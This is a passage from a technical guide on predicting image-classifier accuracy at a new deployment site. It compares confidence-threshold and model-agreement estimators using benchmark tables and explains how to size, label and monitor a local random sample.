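1. Run the model on labelled images from the original source that it didn't train on. Suppose it classifies 900 of 1,000 correctly, or 90%.
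2. Sort these images by the model's confidence and find the threshold that 900 of them exceed. Suppose this is 0.62.
3. Run the model on unlabelled images from the new site and count how many exceed 0.62.
4. If 3,600 of 5,000 do, or 72%, predict an accuracy of 72%.

The method matches only the number of images above the threshold to the number the model got right, so it can estimate overall accuracy but can't identify which answers are wrong. The 900 images above the threshold may include some that the model got wrong.

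Confidence can be the probability of the model's top class or the negative entropy, Σ_j p_j ln p_j, where p_j is the probability the model gives to class j. Negative entropy is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability and lower when several classes share it. Calibrating the model first, by rescaling its confidence to match its accuracy on the original source, usually helps.

The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of three kinds of accuracy estimate for a calibrated DenseNet. "Average confidence" predicts 72% accuracy if the model's mean confidence is 72%. "Two-model agreement" trains the same network twice with different random seeds and predicts 72% if the two give the same answer on 72% of the images.

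| Shift | ATC | Average confidence | Two-model agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 4.9 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| FMoW satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| RxRx1 cell images | 4.5 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| New subtypes in 13 broad classes | 6.6 | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| New subtypes in 26 classes of objects | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

ATC has the smallest error in every row, but its error can still be large. In the last two rows, the classes stay the same but the kinds of object within them change, as when a model is trained on some breeds of dog and tested on others. An average error of 18 points is too large to base a deployment decision on.

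No method can avoid such failures altogether. Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled images determine accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also determines P(Y|X), the relation between image and label. Suppose a model calls a patient ill whenever a scan shows a shadow. At the original hospital, half the patients are ill, and a shadow appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The model is right 80% of the time. At the new hospital, 84% of scans show a shadow, and there are two possible reasons:

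- More patients are ill, and illness looks the same as before (label shift). Then 90% of patients must be ill, and accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%.
- Shadows are more common, but each shadow means what it did before (covariate shift). A patient with a shadow is ill 75% of the time, a patient without one is healthy 87.5% of the time, and accuracy is 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%.

The unlabelled scans are the same in both cases. Only labels, or knowledge of how the hospitals differ, can decide between 88% and 77%.

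### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Two-model agreement can be far too optimistic because networks with similar training often make the same mistakes. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to correct for this with a larger set of models. When the accuracies of many networks on old and new data follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree tend to follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a tester can fit the agreement line and use it in place of the accuracy line:

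1. Run several networks on the original images and on the new ones.
2. For each pair, calculate how often the two agree on each set.
3. Fit a line through these points, after converting the rates to logits or probits.
4. Put a network's known accuracy on the original images into the equation of the line.

The method has a built-in check. If the agreement points don't lie close to a line, the tester shouldn't use the prediction. The paper reports the pattern across many networks and datasets but doesn't claim it is universal. It links the matching slope and intercept specifically to neural networks.

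### Which predictions work on which shifts

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 shifted test sets, 27 of them with images, using 1,444 trained models. For each test set, they ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy and calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks, and n is the number of models. ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a test set if ρ is above 0.7. In the table, "agreement" refers to the method that uses the agreement line, and "stability" measures whether a model gives the same label to slightly altered copies of an image.

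| Test set | Shift | ATC | Agreement | Stability | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R | Style | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 4 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 4 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0 |
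| Terra Incognita | New cameras | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 2 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

Most methods for estimating reliability work on corrupted images, which researchers had mostly used to test them. They work much less well on camera-trap images, images from a new hospital, and the groups on which networks are least accurate. On Camelyon17, a user who picked the network with the best agreement score would tend to get one of the less accurate ones.

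CelebA, a dataset of face images, illustrates one cause. Most blond people in the training images are women, so models confidently label blond men as not blond. Several models make the same mistake, so both confidence and agreement between models are high where they are wrong. When Yu and colleagues made predictions for each class of PACS separately, which involved no such misleading clue, five methods reached average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. CelebA also has only 180 test images of blond men, which makes the true ranking of the models uncertain. This may lower the correlations, but it can't explain the correlation of −0.92 for one of the other methods.

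The correlations don't measure the size of the errors. If three models have true accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% and a method predicts 75%, 80% and 85%, ρ is 1 although every prediction is at least 15 points too high. A high value in the table supports using a method to choose between models, but not to estimate their accuracy. A prediction of overall accuracy can also miss a failure in one group, such as the 37-point drop in Africa on FMoW.

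### Labelling a local sample

The alternative is to label some images from the new site. This requires no assumption about the kind of shift, provided the images are a random sample of those the model will receive and the labels are right. With 500 independent images and 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.026, or 2.6 points either way

The margin of error from labelling 500 images is about as large as ATC's average error on FMoW. But that margin holds for any shift, whereas ATC's error was 2.7 points on one dataset and 18.3 on another, and a tester without labels can't know whether the error is small or large. At 30 seconds per image, the labelling takes a little over four hours. Specialist images take longer and may need two experts.

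| Images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin at 90% accuracy, in points | 8.3 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The number that counts is also often smaller than the total:

- **Small groups.** If a group supplies 10% of 500 images, its own accuracy rests on 50 images and has a margin of about 8 points. The tester can label 250 images from this group and 250 from the rest, which gives each a margin of 3.7 points. To get overall accuracy, weight the two results by their true shares, 10% and 90%.
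- **Rare conditions.** If 5% of patients are ill, 500 images include about 25 ill patients. The share of illness that the model finds then has a margin of about 12 points, however precise the overall accuracy looks.
- **Related images.** Ten photographs of one animal carry less information than photographs of ten animals. If each source supplies m images and r is the correlation between results on images from the same source, n images are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 500 images, m = 10 and r = 0.3, this is 135, and the margin grows from 2.6 to 5.1 points.

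A tester who has labelled 500 local images can compare ATC's predicted accuracy with the measured accuracy to see whether the method works at that site. If it does, ATC can help monitor the model afterwards with little extra work.

### A procedure for a new site

1. **Name the expected shifts.** List what will differ from the training data, such as the camera, the lighting, the people, the season or the mix of classes. Ask the people who will take the pictures. A visit to one Thai clinic would have revealed the dark rooms and slow connections.
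2. **Choose tests that match the list.** Use a public test set with a similar shift to narrow down the candidates, and reject any model that fails badly. Don't expect a lead of one or two points on a benchmark to survive at the site.
3. **Set pass marks before seeing results.** Give every important group its own mark, and set separate marks for missed cases, false alarms and rejected images. An overall rate wouldn't have exposed the differences between groups in British police face searches. Compare the lower end of the margin with the mark. If the mark is 85%, a score of 87% on 200 images isn't enough, because the true accuracy could be 82%. The same score on 1,500 images would pass.
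4. **Label a local sample.** Draw images at random over several days or weeks, including those that staff would normally throw away. Keep all images from one patient, animal or camera together if some of them will serve for training and others for testing. Have two people label a part of the sample to see how often they disagree.
5. **Run the whole process without acting on the results.** Let the model work alongside the existing procedure for a few weeks. Record waiting times, rejected images, failed uploads and cases in which staff ignored the output. If the images are the problem, better lighting or local training data may help. If the process is the problem, change the process.
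6. **Decide what happens after a failure.** If one group misses its mark, the user can collect more data for that group, send its cases to a person or not deploy the model for it. After changing the model, test it on newly labelled images, because the old sample has influenced the change.
7. **Monitor the model in use.** Track the share of images above the ATC threshold and the share of rejections every week, separately for each camera or site. Keep labelling a small random sample too, since confidence can stay high while accuracy falls. Fifty images a month can reveal only a large drop, but after ten months they amount to another sample of 500. Repeat step 4 whenever somebody replaces a camera, updates the model or adds a site.
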